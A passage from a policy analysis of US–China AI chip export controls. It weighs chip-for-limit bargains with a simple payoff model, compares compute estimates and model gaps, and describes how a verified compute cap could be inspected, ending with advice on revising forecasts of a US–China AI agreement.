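Several Americans reject a bargain, for different reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the controls outdated but would not offer better chips in return for Chinese restrictions on open models. They want the AI talks to remain a technical exchange in which neither side makes concessions. Anthropic wants strict controls and argues in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that the United States should not make it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in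 that position. The administration refused to discuss chips in the September talks, so Mallaby's proposal has no visible sponsor in government.

### Whether Beijing wants the chips enough

Chinese AI companies want American chips. Transformer reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that money was not his company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Demand may grow as companies train larger models. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, told Global Times in November 2026 that the H20s and H200s already in China could support companies' current operations for six to twelve months. He expected greater difficulty when companies had to expand their clusters to train the next generation of models.

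The Chinese government is less keen on American chips because it puts self-sufficiency first. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that the authorities see the chips as a vulnerability that Washington could exploit at any time. Lizzi Lee, in the DigiChina forum, described a contest between "security hawks" and "development boosters" and suggested watching actual shipments to see who was winning. The 600,000 or so chips that sat in Hong Kong suggest that the hawks were winning in 2026.

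Beijing seems to want the means of making chips more than the chips themselves. In the August 2025 trade talks, it asked Washington to relax controls that it said hindered Chinese firms from making their own AI chips, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). It made that request as part of a trade deal, not in return for limits on AI. Washington would find the request hard to grant even in return for a large concession, because it would give up most of its future leverage. It could later stop selling finished chips, but it could not take back what Chinese factories had learned from using better tools.

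Finished chips may also become less valuable in bargaining. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to smuggling and algorithms that get more from the same hardware. It accepts that the controls restrict Chinese companies' computing resources. The chips therefore still have some bargaining value, but Washington cannot count on keeping it.

### Whether Washington could keep its promise

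To accept a limit in return for chips, Beijing would need to believe that the chips would keep coming. A president can relax the controls by having BIS issue a rule, but the next president can reverse it just as quickly. Washington restricted the H20 and about three months later promised to license it again, so Chinese officials have recently seen how fast the policy can change.

Congress could break the promise sooner. By mid-November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block individual chip sales. It also contained the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their chips, and the MATCH Act, which would push allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. MacCarthy reports that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported such measures and that the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, apparently did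 too. If the AI OVERWATCH Act became law, Congress could block chip shipments to China even if Beijing had kept its side of a bargain with the president.

The administration has also weakened its own position. Chatham House warned in 2025 that the H20 revenue deal could undermine Washington's credibility and leverage. Beijing has little reason to accept limits on AI in exchange for chips that Washington has been willing to release for 15 per cent of the revenue.

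Pressure from Congress makes American promises less believable and threats to tighten controls more believable, which favours McGuire's approach over Mallaby's. But Rhodium Group thinks that fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will probably stop Washington from committing fully to either bargaining or enforcement.

Bargaining also depends on whether Washington offers chips or rented computing power. Chips in a Chinese data centre keep working if Washington changes its mind, whereas an American supplier could cut off rented computing power within hours. Beijing would therefore have more confidence in chip deliveries, while Washington would have more reason to offer rentals.

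### A bargain in numbers

A simple example shows when an exchange could work. Suppose Washington offers Beijing chips if it agrees to a limit that binds both countries. The table uses invented numbers to score each outcome against the present situation, in which the controls stay and there is no limit.

| Outcome | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Limit without chips | +5 | −3 |
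| Chips without a limit | −2 | +4 |
| Limit and chips | +3 | +1 |

Beijing gains some safety from the limit but loses more by giving up the chance to catch up, so it would accept the limit only if it also got chips. An exchange works when Beijing gains more from the chips than it loses from the limit (here 4 against 3) and Washington gains more from the limit than it loses from the chips (5 against 2).

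Either condition can fail. If Huawei's progress made American chips worth only 2 to Beijing, Beijing would lose a point by accepting the deal. Washington might then offer chipmaking tools worth 6 to Beijing, but if supplying them harmed Washington by 6, Washington would lose a point.

Doubts about Washington's promise have a similar effect. Suppose the chips are worth 4 to Beijing and the limit sets it back 3 whether or not they arrive. If p is the chance that the chips arrive, Beijing accepts only if 4p is greater than 3, so it must be more than 75 per cent confident of getting them.

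The two sides can reduce this risk by exchanging in instalments. Each quarter, Washington could deliver chips worth 1 point to Beijing, while Beijing accepted restraint that set it back 0.75 points. If Congress stopped the shipments after two quarters, Beijing could abandon the limit and be 0.5 points ahead. Instalments would also protect Washington from Beijing taking all the chips and then breaking the limit.

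Pressure changes the "no deal" row instead. If Washington could tighten the controls enough to lower Beijing's score in that row by 4 points, Beijing would prefer the limit without chips, at −3. But Washington would have to be willing to carry out the threat and absorb any retaliation.

Beijing may also refuse a good offer because it expects to get the chips for nothing. Washington has already loosened the H20 and H200 controls without asking for anything on AI. Let q be the chance that it gives away the chips in the example next year, and suppose that otherwise it repeats the same offer. If a year's delay reduces the value of any outcome to Beijing by 20 per cent, waiting is better when:

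0.8 × [4q + 1 × (1 − q)] > 1

Beijing would wait if q, the chance of getting free chips next year, were above one in twelve, or about 8 per cent. If it expected a richer bargain worth 3 points to it instead of free chips, the chance would have to be above one in eight.

Washington can discourage waiting by setting a deadline. If the offer will lapse, waiting makes sense only when 0.8 × 4q is greater than 1, which requires the chance of free chips to be above 31 per cent. But Beijing has to believe the deadline, and repeated extensions would make that harder. Urgency also discourages waiting. If a serious AI incident persuaded Beijing that a year's delay would halve the value of a deal, waiting would make sense only if the chance of free chips exceeded one in three, even with no deadline.

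An unconditional loosening therefore weakens American leverage but does not necessarily destroy it. Washington can still threaten to stop future shipments, and the threat is believable because the shipments leave the United States 2 points worse off. It cannot recover chips it has already delivered, and delivering them without conditions has raised Beijing's estimate of q. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) argues that Beijing is focusing on its long-term position rather than on breakthroughs with Trump, which would also make it patient.

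### Separation: whether governments can limit shared dangers while competing

Neither government needs a concession in return for agreeing to an incident channel, because both can expect to gain from it. This is the core of the argument for keeping export controls out of the AI talks. McGuire and MacCarthy both support that separation, though McGuire wants much tighter controls and MacCarthy thinks they have failed. Beall proposes a "competition floor", above which the United States competes without restraint and below which the two governments coordinate on a few shared dangers. A People's Daily commentary in June 2026 said that competition and cooperation over AI should coexist, according to South China Morning Post's *World does not want AI Iron Curtain, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*.

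The argument depends first on dangers that threaten both countries, whichever one leads in AI. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to worry about AI, since a system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. It thinks the party probably fears an American laboratory rushing out a model more than it fears Chinese developers. McGuire objects that Beijing cares more about catching up. That would limit how much Beijing would sacrifice for safety, but an incident channel requires very little sacrifice.

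Each side can then act on these dangers without waiting for the other. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this a "parallel" approach, in which the two governments share methods and each adopts what it finds useful. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons this way, because neither country's policy depended on the other's. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, which the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use.

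But many techniques will have a less favourable ratio, and the two governments may disagree about the boundary between safety and competition. Yuyuantantian demanded that the participants set that boundary jointly. Cai thinks the two governments could cooperate on safety tests and accident notification, but she does not expect them to cooperate on advanced chips soon.

Finally, the two governments have to stop disputes over chips from spreading to AI safety. So far they have managed this when the AI commitments required little of either side. After Jensen Huang's resignation, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the scandal had ended hopes for AI cooperation, while MacCarthy expected the dialogue to survive tighter controls, which was closer to what happened at Shenzhen.

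Negotiators could not discuss a limit on computing power separately from chip policy, because the limit would restrict chips and most of the agreement's text would be about them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. To enforce the ban, participating governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The draft also includes export controls on chips and on the inputs for making them.

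Existing American rules would be far too loose to serve as such a limit. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre can rent about 758 H200s to a Chinese company without a licence. At their theoretical peak speed, those chips would perform 10^24 operations in just over 15 days.

Shared export controls would have a different form of the credibility problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a system in which exports to listed countries need a licence from an international authority, and finds that such a system would be difficult to protect against a member that later decides to break it.

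Limits on what finished models may do fall between these cases. The two governments could agree not to release models that tests show can help someone make biological weapons, and this wouldn't require counting chips. But if the ban delayed Chinese models more often than American ones, it would soon look like an attempt to gain a competitive advantage, so the trust problem would return even though the agreement didn't cover chips.

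### What each argument predicts

The arguments differ most clearly in what they lead us to expect from Beijing after each kind of change:

| Change in the controls | If trust matters most | If leverage matters most | If the issues are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening | Beijing delays AI talks, sends less expert delegations or rejects American safety proposals | Beijing offers more on AI to regain access or avoid further controls, unless it can find substitutes or retaliate | AI talks continue, and any retaliation falls on trade |
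| Unconditional loosening | AI talks slowly become more candid, if Beijing expects the change to last | Beijing takes what it wants and offers nothing on AI | No change in the AI talks |
| Loosening tied to AI commitments | Beijing accepts only if the same limits bind American companies | Beijing accepts if it values the chips enough and believes the promise | Unnecessary for an incident channel; unavoidable for a limit on computing power |

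Loosening controls on the H20 and H200 chips brought no known Chinese commitment on AI. We would expect this if leverage matters, or if chip controls and limits on AI are separate issues. It is weak evidence against the argument that loosening builds trust, because Beijing had good reason to think the changes might not last.

Washington has not yet publicly offered to loosen chip controls in exchange for a Chinese commitment on AI. Beijing's response to such an offer, even a refusal, would be more informative than its response to another tightening. Haggling over the number of chips or a guarantee of supply would suggest that Washington has leverage. If Beijing objected mainly to who wrote the rules and who inspected whom, distrust would be the larger obstacle, which offering more chips would not remove.

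## What tightening and loosening do to the balance of computing power and to verification

Whatever chip controls signal, they change how much computing power each country has and how well outsiders can count it, and negotiators would have to deal with both. From 2022 to late 2026, the United States received roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China, yet its best models were only months ahead. Analysts disagree about whether such a lead helps or hinders an agreement. The controls' effect on verification gets less attention but may last longer.

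### How much computing power each country has

Analysts compare different chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate where the chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself.

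China's share is smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which draws on company accounts and analysts' estimates, finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25 per cent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Smuggling explains much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One method starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, and gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each sells, and gives about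 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators detect, and the analysts allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The combined estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which would raise China's share at the end of 2025 to about 8 per cent.

China's own output of AI chips is small but growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. In computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of the range. Epoch bases its estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which is what Huawei lacks most. About a third of the 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and half use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories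 can supply. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result, assuming very high production, including two million Huawei chips in 2026. It puts Huawei at 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Both estimates rely on chips' rated speeds, and the real gap is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature. Both leave out other chip designers, such as Cambricon in China and Google in the United States.

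### How far behind China's best models are

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these hardware figures would suggest. Most measurements ask how long ago an American model reached the level that the best Chinese model has now:

- Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. On that index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14.
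- CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.
- Britain's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported in July.
- scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous blogger's analysis, put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in July.

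The gap may have grown since then. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. It cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

The gap looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the two countries' top models, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. These figures are compatible with a gap of several months, because leading models get similar scores on tests that most of them have nearly mastered. Harder tests separate them more. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment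 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the Chinese model significantly below the most recent American ones.

A country with a seventh of the computing power can stay within months of the leader because it can concentrate its chips on a few models and copy methods that already work. Distillation helps too, although nobody outside the companies knows how much. The chip shortage hurts more when a company wants to run many experiments or serve hundreds of millions of users. So controls probably limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit the quality of its best model.

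### Whether a lead or parity makes limits more likely

McGuire and Anthropic want a larger American lead. McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate once it sees that it is losing. Anthropic argues that the countries leading in AI can shape the rules for it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that Washington can control. Some supporters of the controls add that a lead would let American companies slow down without China overtaking them.

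The opposing argument is that rivals sign limits when they are nearly equal, because a country that is behind will not freeze its position and one that is ahead sees no need for a limit. Few people in Washington argue openly for parity with China. But Salib and Goldstein accept the first point when they say that Beijing will reject permanent second place, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that the United States could not pause because China would not supports the second.

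The claim that a lead gives room to slow down is partly right. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules under discussion would cost American companies perhaps 1 to 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. This supports ordinary rules, which the United States could adopt even with a much smaller lead.

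A pause would use up more of the American lead. How long it could last depends on how soon Chinese developers would reach the current American level. From the trends up to July 2026, scaling01 estimated that they would match Anthropic's Mythos about 11 months after its release in April, with a 90 per cent range of roughly nine to 14 months. On that estimate, American companies could have paused for most of a year before losing the lead. The estimate may be too short, since Chinese companies would have had no newer American models to learn from during a pause.

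A government that has room to slow down may not use it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the controls, describes a policy of slowing China while American companies pushed ahead towards human-level AI. The Center for American Progress urged Washington to use the September 2026 dialogue to discuss moderating the pace of development. The dialogue produced an incident channel but no commitment to slow down.

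The history of nuclear arms control gives the parity argument some support. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed international control of atomic energy, and Moscow refused. In 1964, when the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, and Moscow refused again. Talks on SALT I began in 1969, as the Soviet Union was drawing level in launchers.

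The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supports the other side. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each have, because it could not afford to race against American shipyards. It also won a promise that the other two would not build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. So a weaker country may accept an unequal limit if it expects to do worse without one and gets something in return. But Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

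Both arguments also depend on the kind of limit. A common cap would not freeze China's position if it were set above what Chinese companies could already do. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, while Alibaba used 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max. Under a cap of 10^26, Alibaba could have increased its training runs nearly sevenfold, whereas xAI would have had to cut its own by four-fifths. Beijing would have good reason to like that cap, and Washington would be reluctant. A cap of 10^24, as in the draft ban on superintelligence, would make both countries cut back and would leave the American advantage in chips in place.

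The history slightly favours the view that near-parity makes countries more likely to agree to numerical caps on something in which one of them leads. Confidence in this is low because the cases are few and each had several causes. Ordinary changes in the controls cannot produce parity soon. If Beijing admitted all of the roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in May 2026, China would gain about 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is two-thirds of what Huawei will make in 2026, but less than 3 per cent of what Nvidia will make.

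### Why a cap depends on finding the chips

Suppose both governments agree to ban training any model with more than 10^26 operations. Inspectors can count chips, though they cannot count operations from outside. A developer with about 32,500 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, could break the cap in three months. The inspectors therefore need to be confident that neither country has a hidden stock of that size.

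Inspectors would start with the factories. Outside China, TSMC makes most advanced AI processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. With so few producers, inspectors could compare the number of processors with the amount of memory and notice if either count was wrong. They would also need to track each chip by serial number, because an error of 1 per cent in Nvidia's output for 2026 would be 230,000 H100-equivalents, enough for seven forbidden training runs at once.

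Sales records then show who bought each chip and where it went. Customs data can expose gaps in those records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. Mismatches like this can also arise because countries label goods differently, so inspectors can use them to decide where to look but not to establish what happened.

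Next, inspectors visit data centres and compare the chips they find with the records. Nvidia has already done a version of this at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on chips. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 across its sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. The other 50,000 or so might have been in storage or in China. Either way, a difference that large could hide a forbidden run.

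Satellites help find undeclared sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips and supplies 170 megawatts to its computers. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of the site's cooling equipment, company statements and the efficiency of Huawei's chips. In Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, analysts judged that one building was in use, partly because the images showed the coloured streaks that turning fans leave.

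At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, a hidden cluster equal to 32,500 H100s would need almost 70 megawatts. Less efficient chips are easier to find because they need more electricity and cooling. A cheating government could still split the cluster between several ordinary-looking sites, though slow connections between them would make training harder.

Between inspectors' visits, chips could report their location. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. An owner could also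 disconnect a chip, but inspectors would then have a reason to visit.

All this shows where the chips are. Inspectors would still have to learn what the chips are doing, since the same cluster can train a forbidden model or answer harmless questions. To find out, they would need the data centre's own records or monitoring equipment inside it, which companies will resist because either could reveal trade secrets.

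### What licences record and what Chinese production hides

Export licensing already creates some of the records an inspection agency would want. The January 2026 rule for the H200 requires laboratory tests and lists of remote users, and the November 2026 rule gives suppliers a reason to learn who is renting large numbers of chips.

But the records belong to the US government and cover only foreign customers. They leave out the much larger number of chips in American data centres, which China would want to count under any mutual limit. China would be agreeing to an inspection by its rival unless the two governments shared the records or gave them to an international body.

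Loosening controls by licensing chip sales can make the chips easier to count, because legal purchases leave records. A ban removes that legal route, and some buyers turn to smugglers. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China between April and July 2025, while Washington was blocking the H20. Better enforcement, by contrast, would reduce the number of unrecorded chips.

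Chinese-made chips are the larger problem for verification. When Huawei used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, foreign companies held part of the production record. Huawei now relies increasingly on the Chinese foundry SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, whose records only Beijing can open. Washington also cannot require location checks in Huawei's chips.

A few large companies still make most of the chips in this separate supply chain, so inspectors could count its output if Beijing let them in. Otherwise, outsiders have to infer production from estimates of memory, factory capacity and faulty chips, as analysts do now. Those estimates can show that Huawei is far behind Nvidia, but they are much too imprecise to detect 32,500 missing chips.

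### Why Beijing may treat tracking as spying

When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, they cited American proposals for chips that report their location. The summons may have served other purposes, but the worry is reasonable. A map of every advanced chip in China would show which ministries, laboratories and military contractors have the most computing power, and in a war it would also be a list of targets. If an American company controls the software that reports a chip's location, Chinese officials have to trust that the same software cannot shut the chip down.

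Soviet leaders had a similar fear about inspectors, whom they accused of wanting to spy under cover of disarmament. The US government would probably react the same way to Chinese inspectors in American data centres, who might learn how companies train their best models.

Technical design could reduce the problem. Each government could run the servers that check chips on its own territory and share only a count, which the other would confirm through a few surprise inspections. Both could examine the design of the chips' security hardware before accepting it. Beijing would more readily accept a scheme that also covered chips in the United States than the one-sided tracking Congress has proposed. If Congress first makes tracking compulsory as a way of policing China, Chinese officials may see a useful verification tool as something the United States uses against them.

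### How much of China's chip drive the controls caused

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the AI controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan led to a target of meeting about 70 per cent of its chip needs at home by 2025. Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in 2018, four years before the first AI chip rule. The controls did not create the policy, though they may have increased its budget. In May 2024 the government launched a third national fund of 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two combined. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because AI was becoming more important everywhere.

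The controls had a clearer effect on private companies, which had preferred Nvidia. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. Epoch AI attributes the change to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after Washington restricted the H20, which Beijing then prolonged by discouraging purchases. Some buyers were reluctant to switch. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed even with help from Huawei's engineers and went back to Nvidia. By September 2026 DeepSeek was planning a large order of Huawei chips for a new data centre, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

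Loosening the controls does not seem to have weakened China's drive to make its own chips, which suggests that the controls were not its main cause. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 and H200, Beijing rationed imports and reserved state-funded data centres for Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had predicted something like this when it argued against selling China the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. It said that Beijing would create artificial demand for Chinese chips whatever Nvidia sold, and that a shortage of factory equipment limited Chinese producers more than a shortage of customers did.

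Others argue that controls damage the American position they are supposed to protect. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* cites research by James Lewis of CSIS on export controls that backfired. Chen Jing told Global Times that developers have less reason to return to Nvidia once they have adapted their software to Chinese hardware. He expects them to switch first for answering users' questions, which is easier than training. Chinese state media have an interest in saying that American pressure fails, but the mechanism is plausible, and the switch would be slow to reverse.

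Restricting Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while restricting tools and memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would soon have enough capacity for Huawei's processors, which left memory as the main shortage. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

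Together, the controls probably caused most of the shift in private demand towards Chinese chips and a smaller part of the increase in state spending. They probably also held back the supply of Chinese chips. Confidence is moderate for demand and supply but lower for state spending, because Beijing had its own reasons to increase it.

### Effects after one year and after five

The table shows the likely effects of four kinds of move if Washington keeps them in place, which it has often failed to do.

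| Move | China's computing power after one year | After five years | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on finished chips and rented computing | Lower, except where smugglers fill the gap | More customers and better software for Chinese chips | Fewer recorded sales; more chips that inspectors would have to find |
| Tighter limits on tools and memory | Little change while stockpiles last | Much lower | Chinese output stays smaller and easier to account for |
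| Licensed sales of finished chips | Higher, if Beijing admits them | Small effect on Chinese production, because Beijing protects its market | More chips with known buyers |
| Looser limits on tools and memory | Slightly higher | Much higher, and hard to reverse | A larger supply that only Beijing can count |

Tighter limits on finished-chip sales may therefore slow China within a year but speed up its independence within five. Even then, China would have far less computing power than American companies. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But that would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, and enough for many training runs as large as any today. American controls on finished chips would then give Washington much less leverage,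 despite the American lead.

Washington could also loosen its controls by limiting how many chips China can buy instead of how advanced they are. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) argues that the rules should protect America's lead in total computing power instead of keeping Chinese buyers a generation behind. To enforce a ceiling on China's total, officials would need good records of how many chips it already had, including smuggled and domestically made ones. Inspectors under a US–China agreement would face some of the same counting problems.

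These problems get harder with time. In 2026 a large part of China's computing power still comes from Nvidia chips or from Huawei chips with foreign parts, and foreign companies have records of many of them. By 2031 most of it could come from Chinese-made chips. A cap that both sides can verify would then depend much more on Beijing opening its factories to inspectors. If inspections started only then, the inspectors would have to reconstruct years of production from whatever records Beijing had kept.

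## How to revise a forecast of an AI agreement after a change in the controls

A forecaster who gives a verified US–China limit on AI a 10 per cent chance should still give it about 8 to 12 per cent after most changes in the chip controls. A change that the two governments tie to an AI commitment can justify a much larger revision. To reach a figure, the forecaster defines the question, picks a starting forecast, establishes what happened, and estimates how much more or less likely the change would be if an agreement were coming than if it were not.

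### Fixing the question

Before reading about the latest rule, the forecaster should write down the level of agreement, the deadline and the evidence required. For the top level of the scale of cooperative limits, a workable question is whether, by 31 December 2028, both governments will have published the same binding limit on developing or using advanced AI and agreed on how each can check the other. Talks, information exchange and shared principles need separate questions because one event can affect them differently. If Beijing cancelled a meeting on AI, the chance of talks in the next three months would fall sharply, but the chance of a limit by the end of 2028 would fall much less.

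It helps to settle likely disputes about what counts as an agreement in advance. Manifold, a prediction site where people bet play money, has a market on whether US–China government talks will produce a commitment on AI safety benchmarks by the end of 2027. Its rules count separate statements as joint if the governments release them within 24 hours of each other and they refer to a common agreement. Cabinet-level officials or their direct deputies must sign or formally endorse it. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI would not qualify, because Beijing published no matching statement.

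Small differences in wording can change a forecast a great deal. Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, has two similar questions about a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. In December 2024, forecasters on *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35 per cent chance that the United States and China would sign one by 2030. On *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, they gave 20 per cent. The second figure should be lower, because a country can sign a treaty but never ratify it and become a party, as happened with the United States and SALT II. The gap may also reflect how few people answered, since ten months later the two questions had 26 and 22 forecasters.

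### Choosing a starting forecast

Public forecasts are a reasonable place to start, if the forecaster checks their date and wording. On 4 June 2026, Metaculus showed a 9 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* groups the older treaty questions. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* covers a halt with serious enforcement, and another Manifold market covers the chip controls.

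| Date of forecast | Site | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Metaculus | Both countries party to an AI treaty by 2030; by 2035 | 20%; 30% |
| July 2025 | Metaculus | Same | 19%; 30% |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | Same | 16%; 25% |
| December 2024 | Metaculus | Both countries sign an AI treaty by 2030; by 2035 | 35%; 58% |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | Same | 26%; 40% |
| March 2026 | Manifold | International moratorium on frontier AI by the end of 2033 | 23% |
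| May 2026 | Manifold | US lifts controls on current top AI chips, or US and Chinese bodies announce a joint frontier model, by the end of 2026 | 16% |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | US–China agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | 9% |

All these figures predate the incident channel of September 2026, so they are a better guide to the rough size of the chance than to the current odds. The 9 per cent figure most closely addresses the question above. It looks high for a verified limit, since the two governments have not begun to negotiate one, but more reasonable if a promise without inspections also counts. The two Manifold markets had only nine and 18 traders.

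Journalists and officials were also doubtful before the September summit. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was similarly cautious. A former Trump administration official told Politico, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI" (Goddard, 2026, *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*). The official was talking about a grand bargain, so the incident channel that the governments announced three days later doesn't refute the claim.

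A forecast with a deadline should also fall as time passes without an agreement. If a limit has a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2028 and is equally likely to come in any month, six months without one should reduce the figure to about 7.7 per cent. That is a bigger change than most chip rules justify, and a forecaster who doesn't allow for the passage of time may attribute the fall to the latest rule.

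The same calculation explains most of the decline in one of the Metaculus forecasts. Between December 2024 and October 2025, the chance that both countries would be party to a treaty by 2030 fell from 20 to 16 per cent. Time alone would have reduced it to about 17. Washington made five of its main changes to the controls in those ten months, but the forecasters as a group seem to have hardly reacted. The forecast for signing, however, fell from 35 to 26 per cent, when time alone would have reduced it to about 30.

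### Five questions about the move

Before putting a number on a change in the controls, the forecaster should answer five questions:

- What can Chinese buyers lawfully get that they could not get the day before, or the reverse?
- Who ordered the change, and why then?
- Did either government tie it to the AI talks?
- Did the other side cancel anything, or add a restriction of its own?
- Did chips move?

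If the law did not change and no official tied the move to AI, the forecaster can usually leave the forecast alone. The reason for the move matters because a rule that Washington would have issued anyway is weak evidence of where relations are heading. The forecaster can establish a tie to AI from a condition in the legal text, or from an offer or demand that both governments report, but not from a summit in the same week.

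China's responses range from complaints to threats to action. In June 2026, after BIS restated its rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad, the commerce ministry only urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). In November, the ministry went further over the remote-access rule, threatening countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

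In August 2026 Beijing retaliated against measures by the US communications regulator and the Department of Homeland Security, rather than against a chip rule. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) lists tighter controls on drone parts, a security investigation into imported office printers and copiers, and penalties on six American entities. The two governments announced the incident channel 52 days later. For a forecast about AI, a cancelled AI meeting would therefore be much stronger evidence than another trade restriction.

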